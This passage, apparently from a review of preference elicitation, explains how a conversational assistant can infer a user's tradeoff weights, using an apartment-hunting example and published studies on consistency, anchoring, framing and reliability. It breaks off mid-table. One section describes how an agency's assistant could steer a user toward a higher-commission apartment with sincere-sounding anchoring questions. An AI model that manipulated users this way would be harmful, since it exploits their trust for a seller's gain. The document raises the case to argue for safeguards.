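In the best-worst tradeoff method, which Liang and colleagues introduced, the questions provide the answers needed for the product test. The user first identifies the most and least important swings. The assistant then asks for tradeoffs between the most important criterion and each of the others, and between each of the others and the least important. The comparison of the most and least important criteria belongs to both sets, so n criteria require 2n − 3 answers. That is three answers for three criteria, seven for five and 13 for eight, compared with 28 for comparing every pair of eight criteria.

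With three criteria, these are the same three answers as in the product test. If the user also cared about quiet and ranked it between rent and size, the assistant would run the test twice, once through the commute and once through quiet. It could then see which one was causing the conflict.

For each criterion j between the extremes, Liang and colleagues measure the conflict as

|a(best, j) × a(j, worst) − a(best, worst)| / (a(best, worst)² − a(best, worst))

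where a is the ratio between two swings that the user's answer implies. For the user who said 20 minutes, this is |2.5 − 5| / (25 − 5), or 0.125. The method sets no limit for three criteria. With four criteria, and a best swing worth five times the worst, the limit is 0.31.

Liang and colleagues derived these limits from simulated answers. The two sets of tradeoffs ranked the criteria in the same order in half of the simulated cases and in different orders in the other half. Each limit is set where it misclassifies the same share of each group. Passing therefore suggests that the user has ranked the criteria consistently, but it is little evidence of whether a close choice, such as the one between A and B, is safe. The method also checks the two rankings directly, which helps.

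If the answers still conflict, the method finds the weights that minimize the largest mismatch. In Sun and colleagues' version, the apartment hunter's conflicting answers give weights of 0.560, 0.315 and 0.125, so A again ranks first. Combining conflicting answers this way does not replace asking the user about them.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the combined weights reduce anchoring by comparing them with weights from two one-sided versions of the method, one using only the most important criterion as the reference and the other only the least important. The combined method gave the most important criterion an average weight of 0.58 and the middle one 0.30, both between the averages from the one-sided versions. Its rankings of simulated apartments also agreed better with those from each one-sided version (correlations of 0.81 and 0.87) than the one-sided rankings agreed with each other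 (0.69).

The researchers conclude that the method is effective against anchoring. But a compromise between two sets of weights will normally fall between them, whether or not it is closer to what people want, and the researchers couldn't check this because nobody knew the participants' true weights. They also left out the step in which people see conflicts between their answers and revise them, so the experiment tested the averaging but not the consistency check.

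Conflicts between answers can be small. One participant weighted rent 2.4 times as heavily as the commute, the commute twice as heavily as the distance to the shops, and rent 4 times as heavily as the distance to the shops, where the product test requires 4.8 (2.4 × 2). The weight of rent was 0.60 when calculated from the two comparisons involving rent and 0.57 from the two involving the shops, a difference that would change few recommendations.

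### Longer lists

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found that inconsistency rises with the number of criteria. On their measure, 0 means the answers agree perfectly and 1 means they leave the weights completely open. Tradeoff answers averaged 0.15 with three criteria, 0.22 with four and 0.29 with five. Inconsistency also rose in all four versions of the analytic hierarchy process they tried.

*On the Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparisons* (Mazurek and Perzina, 2017) reported a different result. People familiar with Saaty's method compared three to seven items without knowing what the study was about, and their consistency ratios did not rise with the number of items. Only 3 per cent of the tables were perfectly consistent, and 36 per cent had ratios above 0.10.

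Differences between the two measures may explain much of the disagreement. Saaty's ratio partly corrects for the length of the list because it divides by the random index, which grows from about 0.58 for three items to 1.32 for seven. The other measure reflects how far apart the answers leave the weights, and a longer list has more ways to compare two criteria indirectly, so answers can disagree in more places. People may therefore answer each question about as well as they would with a shorter list and still produce more conflicts. With eight criteria, an assistant should expect some conflicts and raise only those that could change the recommendation.

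### Why consistent answers can be wrong

In the job experiment, 36 of the 373 people who completed the tradeoff questions gave perfectly consistent answers, and all 36 rated every criterion as equally important. Some may have believed this, but giving the same answer every time is also the easiest way to finish a questionnaire. An apartment hunter who did this would pass the product test, since 1 × 1 = 1, and be recommended apartment C instead of B.

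In Mulye's example, someone judges the relative heights of three buildings that are 100, 200 and 400 metres tall. They say that the second is twice as tall as the first, the third is three times as tall as the second, and the third is six times as tall as the first. These answers are perfectly consistent with each other, but the third building is only four times as tall as the first.

A user who ignores the ranges can also give consistent answers. If they give the same three ratios after C is gone and the rent scale is shorter, the products still match, but the assistant recommends A instead of B.

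Answers may also be consistent because the user can see the first two and calculates the third from them, in which case the third adds no information. In *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model scores the options itself and the system checks those scores for consistency, which tests the model's coherence and not what a user wants.

Mulye tested whether more consistent answers give weights that predict preferences better. He had 120 business students compare the features of running shoes, calculated their weights, and used these to predict how each student would rate or rank five other shoes not used in the calculation. Predictions were slightly better for more consistent students. The correlations between inconsistency and accuracy were between −0.21 and −0.27, and all five of a student's consistency ratios together explained only 12 per cent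 of the variation in accuracy. The true link might be stronger, because students could revise their comparisons to make them more consistent and nobody recorded who did. But getting the ratios took 24 comparisons for a product with four features, in a session of about half an hour.

Expert Choice compares the ratio to body temperature. A fever shows that something is wrong, but a normal temperature doesn't show that a person is healthy.

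### Checks beyond consistency

Before asking more questions, the assistant can vary the user's answers to see how wrong they would have to be to change the top-ranked option. Analysts call this sensitivity analysis. It is easiest to follow if the assistant expresses the weights as prices and changes one while keeping the other fixed.

| Price | User's answer | B stays best |
|---|---|---|
| One minute off the commute | €12 a month | From €10.80 to €21.60 |
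| One extra square metre | €4 a month | Up to about €8.60 |

The value the user places on space could double without changing the recommendation, but if the value they place on a minute of commuting time fell by 10 per cent, A would score as high as B. If the assistant has time for only one more question, it should ask about the commute.

Changing one price at a time can make a recommendation look safer than it is. At €11 a minute and €8 a square metre, each price is within its limits, but A beats B by €18 a month. The assistant should also try changing prices together, especially when the changes favour the same alternative.

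The sensitivity analysis identifies a good question to repeat. After a few other questions, the assistant can ask again what a 15-minute commute would be worth. If the user now says €420 instead of €480, A becomes the better choice, and the assistant should say that the two options are too close to separate. Repeating a question reveals random error, but not a mistake the user makes every time.

A held-out choice tests the weights against an answer that wasn't used to set them. Before revealing the scores, the assistant shows the user two real listings, such as B and C, and asks which they would take. The weights predict that the user will choose B, which scores higher by €96 a month. If the user picks C, the weights, the value functions or the list of criteria may be wrong. For example, C may have a balcony that nobody mentioned, which cross-checking rent, commute and size against each other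 would not have revealed.

One surprising choice is weak evidence, though. Under the logistic model from the previous section, with τ at €60, a user with exactly these weights would still pick C about one time in six. People also tend to favour the most important criterion when choosing, so choosing the cheaper apartment is less informative than choosing the more expensive one. The assistant can ask the user for the reason, which may be more useful than the choice.

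The best way to catch a user who has ignored the ranges is to read back the prices their weights imply. The user who kept the old ratios on the shorter rent scale has implied that cutting the commute from 55 minutes to 15 is worth €240 a month. Someone who would really pay €480 has a good chance of noticing the error when the assistant states that figure.

### Whether revising improves the weights

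If inconsistency were mostly error, removing it should bring the weights closer to what people want. The few experiments on this are discouraging. *Are inconsistent decisions better?* (Linares, 2009) had graduate students make pairwise comparisons and found that removing the contradictions from their answers did not make the answers represent their preferences better. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* adds that 18 students ranked cars, an algorithm corrected their answers, and most of them said the new ranking was no improvement.

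When answers are inconsistent, an algorithm cannot determine which one was the mistake, so asking the person again should work better than correcting the answers automatically. *Evaluating Comparison Between Consistency Improving Method and Resurvey in AHP* (Raharjo, Halim and Wanto, 2001) compared the two approaches. The automatic method could repair only 47 per cent of the inconsistent tables, and only two-thirds of those repairs matched what people said when asked again. The researchers preferred asking again, although it took longer.

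*Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction* (Antoniades and Ishizaka, 2014) tested guided revision with 31 people. Participants compared five ways of getting to an airport, then the distances of five cities from Portsmouth. If the consistency ratio was too high, an analyst pointed out the most inconsistent comparison, and the participant could change it or move on to the next. This continued until the ratio fell below 0.10 or the participant refused any more changes.

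Revision made the answers more consistent, but participants did not clearly prefer the result. Of the 22 who had revised their travel answers, 9 chose the revised ranking as the best match for their preferences, 7 chose an automatically corrected one and 6 chose the original, without knowing how each had been made. For the cities, where the true distances were known, the original ranking was closest to them for 20 of the 31 people, the revised one for 9 and the automatically corrected one for 2. Antoniades and Ishizaka conclude that revising is not worth the effort.

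The city result may be less damaging than it looks. Of the 31 people, 13 revised nothing, so their original and revised rankings were identical. If all 13 were counted in favor of the original ranking, then among the 18 who revised, the revised ranking was closest for 9 and the original for 7. That is too few people to show whether revision helps or hurts.

The procedure also gave participants a target, a ratio below 0.10, which they could reach by changing whichever answer was easiest to change, without reconsidering what they wanted. Liang and colleagues' revision step has a similar weakness because it calculates the range of answers that would pass. But they say that people whose answers are already acceptable needn't revise them, because perfect consistency is not the aim.

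An assistant has less reason to push for a target level of consistency. It can point out a conflict once, if the conflict affects the choice, and keep the original answers on record. If the apartment hunter explains that the 20 minutes was a guess and that €120 is about right, the assistant can drop the 20-minute answer. If the apartment hunter changes 20 to 10 only to make the numbers agree, the weights become more consistent, but the assistant has no more reason to trust them.

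## Asking for weights in conversation

Most of the experiments described so far used questionnaires, with a box for each answer. In a chat, earlier answers scroll out of sight, or are never visible if the user is speaking. People also reply in sentences, volunteer information, ask what a question means and say "it depends". An assistant therefore needs questions that work without a form, and a way to turn ordinary remarks into limits on the weights.

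### Procedures that work in dialogue

A question suits dialogue if it makes sense on its own and asks for the kind of answer people give in everyday life. Ranking the swings meets both conditions because the user only has to say which improvement they would want first. Asking for a price also works, since tenants already think in monthly amounts. The tradeoff procedure works if the assistant breaks it into choices, although users tend to favour their most important criterion when choosing.

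Swing weighting is harder to do in conversation because the assistant has to describe the worst apartment and the 100-point swing again each time it asks for a score. The analytic hierarchy process uses phrases that sound conversational, but the user never sees the numbers the software substitutes for them. The even swaps method needs a table that changes after every answer, which the assistant can show in a chat window but not by voice.

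*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of letting a language model ask the questions. The study recruited 388 people and covered three subjects: which articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Some participants spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

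Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three subjects, though for the bread question the difference could have been due to chance. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less. The written paragraphs were sometimes wrong. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Participants only had to accept or reject each case, so the experiment did not test whether GPT-4 could learn how much of one thing they would give up for another.

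### The apartment decision as a conversation

Suppose the user has already chosen rent, commute and size as criteria for an apartment. The assistant begins with the ranges: "Apartments in your search cost €900 to €1,500 a month, are 15 to 55 minutes from work and measure 40 to 70 m². If an apartment cost €1,500, was 55 minutes away and measured 40 m², which of these would you first improve to the best in its range? Which would you improve next?"

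The user replies, "Rent, then the commute. More space would be nice, but I wouldn't pay more than €120 a month for all of it." The assistant asked about improvements rather than importance, so the ranking applies to the stated ranges. The user has also volunteered a price for the third swing, so the assistant doesn't need to ask for it.

The assistant then asks about the money tradeoff: "If an apartment is 55 minutes from work, how much more rent would you pay each month for the same apartment 15 minutes away?" The user says €480. The assistant has not suggested a figure that could anchor the answer. The answer also fits the ranking, because €480 is less than the €600 rent swing. If the user had said €700, that would have contradicted the ranking, and the assistant could have pointed this out.

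The assistant then checks the answer by asking about a smaller improvement: "And if it were 25 minutes away instead of 55?" The user says, "About €350." At €480 for 40 minutes, 30 minutes should be worth €360, so the two answers nearly agree. The assistant chose this question because A and B differ by exactly those 30 minutes. B costs €300 more and is 6 m² smaller, a difference the user values at €24, so B is better only if the time saved is worth more than €324. If the user had answered €300, the choice would have been too close to call.

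The assistant reads the weights back as prices: "A minute off the commute is worth about €12 a month to you, and an extra square metre about €4. Does either figure look wrong?" The user would find it much harder to tell whether weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 were wrong.

The user accepts both prices, and the assistant makes its recommendation: "I'd choose B. It costs €300 a month more than A, but you value the shorter commute at about €350 and the lost floor area at only €24. If saving those 30 minutes is worth less than about €325 to you, A would be the better choice. C costs €300 more than B, and you value its improvements over B at about €200."

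The user has replied four times. The recommendation ends with a condition about a figure the user has just thought about, so they can change the result without going through the whole conversation again.

### Criteria first, then apartments

The assistant in this exchange asked about criteria before it mentioned any particular apartment. In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested whether people prefer that order. They showed 328 people eight scenarios, which ranged from a user with vague wishes to one who knew fairly exactly what they wanted, and asked which of several replies was best. In the early scenarios, most people preferred a question about criteria. As the wishes became more specific, more people preferred to choose between particular items, and by the later scenarios this was the more popular option.

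The participants judged replies in prepared conversations, so the result shows how people like to be asked, not which questions lead to better recommendations. The researchers also trained a film recommender, COPE, with separate modules for asking questions and recommending, and tested it on recorded conversations. COPE included the right film in its top ten 31.4 per cent of the time. A version without the separate modules did so 33.5 per cent of the time, but was worse at telling which of two replies people had preferred. Choosing the right kind of question may therefore make a conversation more pleasant without improving the recommendation.

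Even human judges found it hard to say when a question was needed. Three annotators read each of the 3,437 turns that a model had flagged. Their agreement on whether to ask about preferences was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on which kind of question to use (0.53).

Leaving the listings until later also helps with eliciting tradeoff weights. If the user picks C over B at the start, the assistant can't tell whether the reason was the commute, the space or a balcony in the photographs. Once the assistant has prices for the commute and the space, it can test them against the same choice.

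A model can also learn to ask broad questions before narrow ones. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues started with written profiles of film tastes, based on real viewers' ratings. A large model sorted each profile from general to specific, wrote questions about its contents and deleted the answers one at a time until the profile was empty. The researchers then trained a small model, Gemma 7B, on these steps in reverse, so that it learned to choose the next question based on what was already in the profile.

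They tested the trained model on simulated users, with up to ten questions each, and compared the profile it built with the original. The ROUGE score, which measures overlapping wording, rose from 0.40 before training to 0.68 after. The model asked about genre and era first, and about humour and atmosphere towards the end. But a profile that lists action films and Steven Spielberg doesn't show which the viewer would give up for the other, so a model could recover the whole text and still have no information about the weights.

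PREFDISCO, the benchmark in which models asked too few questions about how users wanted things explained, comes closer to measuring tradeoffs. Li and colleagues give each simulated user a weight for every relevant dimension and score an explanation by summing its weighted ratings, much as in the additive model. In their formal description, however, questions reveal only the level the user prefers on a dimension, such as more or less jargon, and are not designed to reveal the dimension's weight.

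Asking helped only a little. On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, the best result for any of the 21 models on any task was about 40. Models that asked more questions generally fitted their answers to the user better (correlation 0.445). Personalising also reduced the share of correct answers, from 65.2 per cent to 60.1 per cent when models had to discover the preferences and to 61.8 per cent when they received them at the start. An apartment assistant can avoid this loss of accuracy by leaving the scoring to ordinary software and using the language model only for the conversation.

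### Turning remarks into bounds

People often reveal something about their weights before anyone asks. Suppose the apartment hunter opens with "I'm flexible on price." They could mean it, since they would pay €300 a month more for B than for A. A model converting this statement into weights might give rent 0.2 and the other two criteria 0.4 each. C would then win, with 0.80 to B's 0.52.

Those weights imply that the user would pay €30 a month for each minute saved and €40 for each extra square metre, when the right prices are €12 and €4. The remark contains none of these figures. It suggests only that the user has no strict rent limit, and even that is worth confirming.

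A safer approach is to turn each remark into a bound wide enough that the user's real preference is very unlikely to fall outside it. The table does this for four remarks and keeps the earlier bounds at each step.

| Remark | Bound | Apartments that could be best |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm flexible on price." | No strict rent limit | A, B or C |
| "Rent comes first, but the commute is a close second." | The commute swing is worth €300 to €600 a month, and the size swing no more than that | A, B or C |
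| "More space would be nice, but not for more than €100 or so." | The size swing is worth at most €150 | A or B |
| "I'd happily pay €450 more to be 15 minutes from work instead of 55." | The commute swing is worth at least €450 | B |

After the fourth remark, B is the best choice for every pair of prices within the bounds, so the assistant doesn't need an exact weight. If the user had stopped after the third remark, the assistant could have worked out that a question about the commute would reduce the possible regret most.

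The bounds still depend on a guess that this person uses "close second" to mean "worth at least half as much". The assistant can test the guess by stating the bound in money and asking, "I take it that cutting the commute from 55 minutes to 15 is worth at least €300 a month to you?" Users can usually answer this more easily than they can give an exact price.

The assistant has to decide what kind of statement the user has made before it changes any weight, because some remarks do not describe weights. "I don't need more than 50 m²" describes the value function for size, which becomes flat at 50 m². "Nothing over 50 minutes" may be a strict limit or a strong preference. The meaning of "I'm sick of my commute" depends on how long the current commute is.

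### How well models infer importance

*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tests whether language models can tell from a dialogue which of a buyer's requirements matters least. In each of the 122 cases, no car in the catalogue meets all of the buyer's requirements, so the system has to drop the least important one and recommend the best car that remains. The researcher drew each simulated buyer's weights at random, and GPT-5 wrote a short description of a person with matching priorities.

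In one method, the model scored each requirement's importance from 0 to 1 as soon as the buyer had talked about it. In another, it read the whole conversation and then divided a total weight of 1 among the requirements. When there were only two requirements, the small model Qwen3-8B picked the more important one 63 per cent of the time with the first method and 66 per cent with the second, compared with about 50 per cent by chance.

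Training helped somewhat. Scoring after each answer identified the right requirement in 52 per cent of test cases, up from 44, and the right car in 48 per cent, up from 36. Reading the whole conversation identified the right requirement in 56 per cent of cases, but the right car in only 36 per cent. There were only about 25 test cases, so these gains amount to two to four cases each. Current assistants use much larger models and may do better.

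A larger model would not fix the rule itself. Suppose the apartment hunter asks for a rent of at most €1,150 and a commute of at most 30 minutes, and none of the three apartments meets both limits. Rent has the higher weight, so the rule drops the commute limit and selects A. But B is only €50 over the rent limit, and it is worth €36 a month more to this user than A. The importance of a requirement doesn't show how far the user would relax it, so the system should ask whether they would pay the extra €50.

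In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) had models set weights using only a user's written statement of priorities. In one version of LISTEN, the model reads the statement and gives each numerical criterion a weight. Software finds the option with the highest score, and the model examines that option and revises the weights. This repeats for up to 25 rounds. The user answers no questions, so later rounds can correct a misreading of the statement but add no information about what the user wants.

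The first round also risks the old mistake of asking how important each criterion is without giving its range. In the published algorithm, the first prompt contains the user's statement and definitions of the criteria. The software then applies the weights to scales from 0 to 1, whose ends depend on the available options.

The researchers tested LISTEN on two flight searches, a headphone purchase and a university exam timetable. For each task, one person with experience of it wrote the statement and ranked between 11 and 16 of the best options. The weighting version did well when many different sets of weights led to one of those options. It did worse when the statement included strict requirements, which a sum of weighted scores represents poorly. Removing these requirements from the headphone statement improved its results considerably. A second version, in which the model chose winners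 from small batches and then picked among the winners, was more reliable but produced no weights for the user to inspect.

The most telling comparison was with other people, who worked from the same statements and whose choices varied widely. The best were very good, but many readers chose something the original person had not ranked at all. With only four such results per task, the size of the problem is uncertain. Still, if human readers cannot tell from a paragraph what its author would choose, the paragraph probably leaves out information that a model would need too.

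### Weights that nobody gave

Some systems supply the weights themselves. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had models carry out the whole analytic hierarchy process without a user. The models chose the criteria, compared them in pairs, calculated the weights and picked an answer.

GPT-4o-mini answered 73.3 per cent of 60 legal questions correctly with ordinary prompting and 78.3 per cent when it followed the process. It scored highest, 81.7 per cent, when several copies of the model shared the work. Of the three smaller open models, two did worse with every version of the process than with ordinary prompting, and the third did no better with any version. Mistral's score fell from 68.3 per cent to as low as 36.7 per cent.

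These questions have correct answers, such as the category a trademark belongs to, so a model that invents sensible criteria and weights can be right without asking anyone. But the right apartment depends on what this tenant would give up. A model that gives rent 0.40, commute 0.35 and size 0.25 may describe a typical tenant quite well. But those weights put apartment C first, with a score of 0.60, and this tenant would lose €96 a month by taking C instead of B.

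The calculation also makes the guess look more reliable than it is. The output includes a table of comparisons, weights to two decimal places and perhaps a good consistency ratio, even though the user hasn't answered any questions. If an assistant has to start with assumed weights, it should say so, express the weights as prices and ask the user to correct them.

### Letting the user edit the inferences

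Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested a way for people to correct what a system has inferred about them. A language model first found ten dimensions on which options differ, such as the emotional depth of a film. Each participant then made 20 choices; 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and 449 chose between films. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences in plain language, for example that they liked emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

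The researchers measured how well the resulting models predicted choices that were not used to fit them. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a model with the same ten dimensions but no corrections.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The loss for films was small enough to be due to chance. The corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, as is usual with a new user. These figures come from models that the researchers refitted afterwards with better settings, so the version participants used would have gained less.

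In every group, participants preferred the summary that included their corrections, even for the films where keeping or removing inferences had not improved the predictions. As with the job hunters who approved of conflicting scores, a user's approval of a summary is weak evidence that its weights are right.

Users may find prices easier to correct than these summaries. Two people can both "love" short commutes and differ by hundreds of euros in what they would pay for one. A statement that a minute less commuting is worth €12 a month is specific enough for the user to reject. The experiment did not test prices, so this argument rests on how the statements are worded.

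### How questions can move the weights

The user's answer can depend on which examples the assistant shows, which criterion it puts first, what default it sets and which figure it mentions. For example, if the user starts from the assistant's figure and moves only two-thirds of the way to their own, the weight they state will be off by a third of the difference between the two.

| Assistant's opening question | User's answer | Recommendation |
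|---|---|---|
| "Would you pay €300 more for the 15-minute commute, or some other amount?" | €420 | A |
| "Would you pay €600 more for the 15-minute commute, or some other amount?" | €520 | B |
| "Would you pay €600 more for 70 m² instead of 40, or some other amount?" | €280 | C |

The prices the user isn't asked about stay at their correct values. All three questions sound neutral, and the user answers each one sincerely, but each leads to a different apartment. If a letting agency earned a larger commission on C, its assistant could steer the user there by asking the third question, without saying anything false.

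Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, studied how a conversation affects the choices that follow it. They had 1,648 people answer a chatbot's questions about their preferences and then make decisions adapted from six classic experiments. Half the decisions tested framing (describing the same options in different words), and half tested status quo bias, the tendency to favour an option because it is described as the current one.

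Some participants had an easy conversation, with yes-or-no questions such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare performers whose fees, ratings and number of shows were defined in terms of one another, and then remember the details. They found this much more demanding. The harder conversation resembles a long series of tradeoff questions, although it was deliberately about a different subject from the decision that followed.

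| Decision | Effect after easy conversation | Effect after hard conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a risky or a safe plan, with the outcome reworded | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Choosing public transport or a car, with or without an environmental message | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Choosing a restaurant, with distance in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Dividing a budget, with one option as the status quo | 0.78 | 0.79 |
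| Choosing an investment, with one option as the status quo | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Choosing a college job, with one option as the status quo | 0.46 | 0.58 |

On this scale, 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Two framing effects grew after the hard conversation, while status quo bias stayed about the same. Pilli and Nallur conclude that complex dialogue can strengthen framing effects.

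That conclusion is less secure than the table suggests, because the paper's 95 per cent intervals are too narrow to match its p-values. For the transport decision after the easy conversation, for example, the interval excludes zero, but the p-value is 0.39. Intervals wide enough to match the p-values would overlap for the easy and hard conversations, so the growth could be partly or wholly due to chance. The evidence that status quo bias occurs in a chat is stronger, since the bias appeared clearly in two of the three decisions after both kinds of conversation. An assistant that calls A "your current favourite" may therefore make the user less likely to choose B.

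The chatbot in this experiment was not selling anything, and it affected choices rather than stated weights. Pilli and Nallur also describe earlier work in which chatbots and robots were more persuasive than people when promoting environmentally friendly behaviour, and in which a more lifelike synthetic voice subtly influenced decisions. These results make it plausible that an assistant could change a user's weights, but they don't show by how much.

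In a 2023 experiment, Li and colleagues found no sign that being interviewed by GPT-4 influenced people's later judgments. About the same proportion of people said yes to each test question whether GPT-4 had interviewed them or they had only written a paragraph. But comparing group averages would miss changes that cancelled out, with some people moving towards yes and others towards no. GPT-4 also had no instruction to favour any answer, so the experiment did not test deliberate steering.

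### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is to let the user name the first figure, as in the apartment conversation. The evidence for this is indirect. Experiments with scores and matching questions suggest that people stay too close to where they start, and the assistant removes one such anchor by not suggesting a figure. Some users won't be able to answer without a suggestion, and the assistant then has to offer one.

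The system can reduce the opening figure's influence by asking again later, starting from the opposite end of the range. If an opening figure of €300 produces an answer of €420 and one of €600 produces €520, the €100 gap shows how much the opening figure affects the answer. The average, €470, happens to be close to the user's €480 and leads the system to recommend B. The user may remember the first answer and repeat it, so close agreement is weaker evidence than a large gap.

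An assistant can also keep the earlier questions short and avoid making the user remember figures. The framing results give some reason to do this before a recommendation, and it makes the conversation easier in any case. The assistant can describe the options in the same order and units throughout without extra effort.

There is better evidence for letting users edit the inferred weights, but it concerns accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that corrections often improved predictions, but they did not test whether editing protects people from a system that is steering them. In their five-step version, the system selected a level before the user saw the scale, and that level could act as a default. To avoid setting a default, an assistant could leave the scale blank, though this would take the user a little more effort.

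Li and colleagues call for systems to be open about how they learn and use people's preferences, though their benchmark does not test whether openness helps. For an apartment assistant, this could mean keeping a record of each question, any figure it contained and the user's answer. Someone reviewing many such records could see whether the assistant regularly mentioned high prices for space when the agency wanted to let large apartments, which a single user would be unlikely to notice.

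Pilli and Nallur suggest a more ambitious safeguard, in which a system predicts when a user is likely to make a biased choice and adapts the conversation. They showed that language models could reproduce the main patterns of bias in their data, with the GPT-4 family doing best, but they did not test an intervention. A seller could use the same predictions to find the wording most likely to work, so whether the predictions protect the user depends on who controls the assistant.

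## How well elicited weights match what the user wants

Even if an assistant states the ranges, avoids leading questions and clears up contradictions, the weights it elicits may not match what the user wants. A tape measure can show that a listing gives the wrong floor area, but the only evidence about a tradeoff weight is what the same person says, chooses or feels at some other time, and that evidence has errors too. Bottomley and Doyle (2013), in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements*, avoided this problem much as Rezaei did, by testing rating methods on perceptual tasks with known answers, so their results don't show how well people judge what they want.

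Researchers therefore use four substitutes for a comparison with the true weight.

| Test | What researchers compare | How wrong weights could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on another day | Two sets of weights from one person | The person makes the same mistake twice |
| Agreement with past choices | Stated weights and weights fitted to the person's choices | The choices share the error |
| Prediction of new choices | The option the weights favour and the one the person takes | The options differ so much that rough weights are enough |
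| Satisfaction with the outcome | How people feel later about what they chose | People grow to like what they have |

A user can give the same weights each time they are asked and still choose an option those weights don't favour. For example, a user might give all three apartment swings 100 points today and again next month. Those weights favour C, but the user may well take B.

### The same answer on another day

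In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) had 220 German adults use swing weighting to weight nine health and wellbeing problems, such as pain, exhaustion and loneliness. The participants repeated the exercise about two weeks later.

Only 42 per cent of participants put the same problem first both times. The two sets of scores agreed poorly for five of the nine problems and moderately for the other four. Rankings of complete states of health, calculated from each person's answers, had a correlation of only 0.26 between the two occasions. The group averages hardly moved, because individual changes cancelled out. Stable averages are enough for a health service that needs one set of weights for a population, but an assistant needs reliable weights for an individual user.

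Some of the instability probably came from inattention, since 24 of the 220 people reported a different level of education the second time. Several of the problems may also have seemed about equally bad, in which case a change at the top of the ranking means little. But the researchers had excluded people who gave more than two illogical answers, and they say this may have made agreement look better than it was.

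Weights can change without changing the recommendation. *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods* (Bottomley, Doyle and Green, 2000) and *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001) collected weights from the same people twice and applied both sets to simulated options. The table shows how often the two sets led to the same choice.

| Instruction | Same option both times |
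|---|---|
| Give the most important criterion 100 and rate the others against it | 91% |
| Rate each criterion from 0 to 100 | 87–88% |
| Give the least important criterion 10 and rate the others against it | 75% |
| Divide 100 points among the criteria | 74% |

The first instruction resembles swing weighting and the third resembles SMART, so these results favour starting from the most important attribute. People also preferred the two instructions with the most repeatable results. But a repeatable method isn't necessarily accurate. Someone who always rounds to 100, 90 and 80 will give very consistent weights that may still be too even. Dividing 100 points did worst here, yet in a small trial by Veldwijk and colleagues it brought patients' weights closer to their choices.

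*Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods* (Lienert, Duygan and Zheng, 2016) reports a similar pattern in a real decision about wastewater systems in Switzerland. People's weights changed over time, but they changed less with swing weighting than with a variant that combined swing weighting with SMART. Even so, one of the six options came first or second in 92 per cent of the elicitations.

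A change in the scores is more likely to alter the ranking when the options are close. Lowering the apartment hunter's commute score from 80 to 70 is enough to put A ahead of B, but C overtakes B only if the score for size rises from 20 to 43. An assistant can therefore be much more confident in ranking B above C than in ranking B above A.

People repeat coarse answers more reliably than exact ones. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* reports a retest in which 25 of 43 people chose the same price band as before, but only 14 of 42 named the same exact amount. Almost everyone also gave the same answer about whether they would take the test at all, but this was to be expected because nearly all of them had said yes. An answer such as "at least €450 for the shorter commute" is therefore more likely than "€480" to stay the same if an assistant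 asks again.

People may change an answer because they have changed their minds or because of random error. *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment* (Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet, 2016) helps to separate the two. Swiss households were asked to choose between two plans for cleaner water, at different costs, or keeping things as they were. When one survey repeated a question, 80 per cent of people gave the same answer. People repeated 63 per cent of their choices after six months and 59 per cent after two years.

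So a fifth of the answers changed within a single sitting, too soon for people's tastes to have changed much. Between six months and two years, agreement fell by only another four points. Random error seems to explain much of the disagreement, though the comparison is rough because different groups answered the immediate and the later repeats. People who had felt more certain of a choice were more likely to repeat it, which is a reason for an assistant to ask how sure the user is.

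### Whether people know how they chose

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices, and that the reasons they give are often plausible guesses made afterwards. If that is true of tradeoffs, asking users for weights is a poor way to learn what matters to them.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test so far of whether people know how they make choices. Morris and colleagues point out that similar studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted criteria. In those studies, someone who used a shortcut and described it correctly could seem not to know how they had chosen.

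The main analysis covers five studies and 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, 723 people each made 100 choices between two options described on nine criteria. Two of these three studies used imaginary rental homes, with criteria such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it later.

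Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had put on each criterion and whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on a single criterion, treating every criterion they considered as equally important, or noting which option was better on each criterion and ignoring by how much. The researchers found the weights and the method that best explained each person's 100 choices, and compared these with the person's report.

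| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
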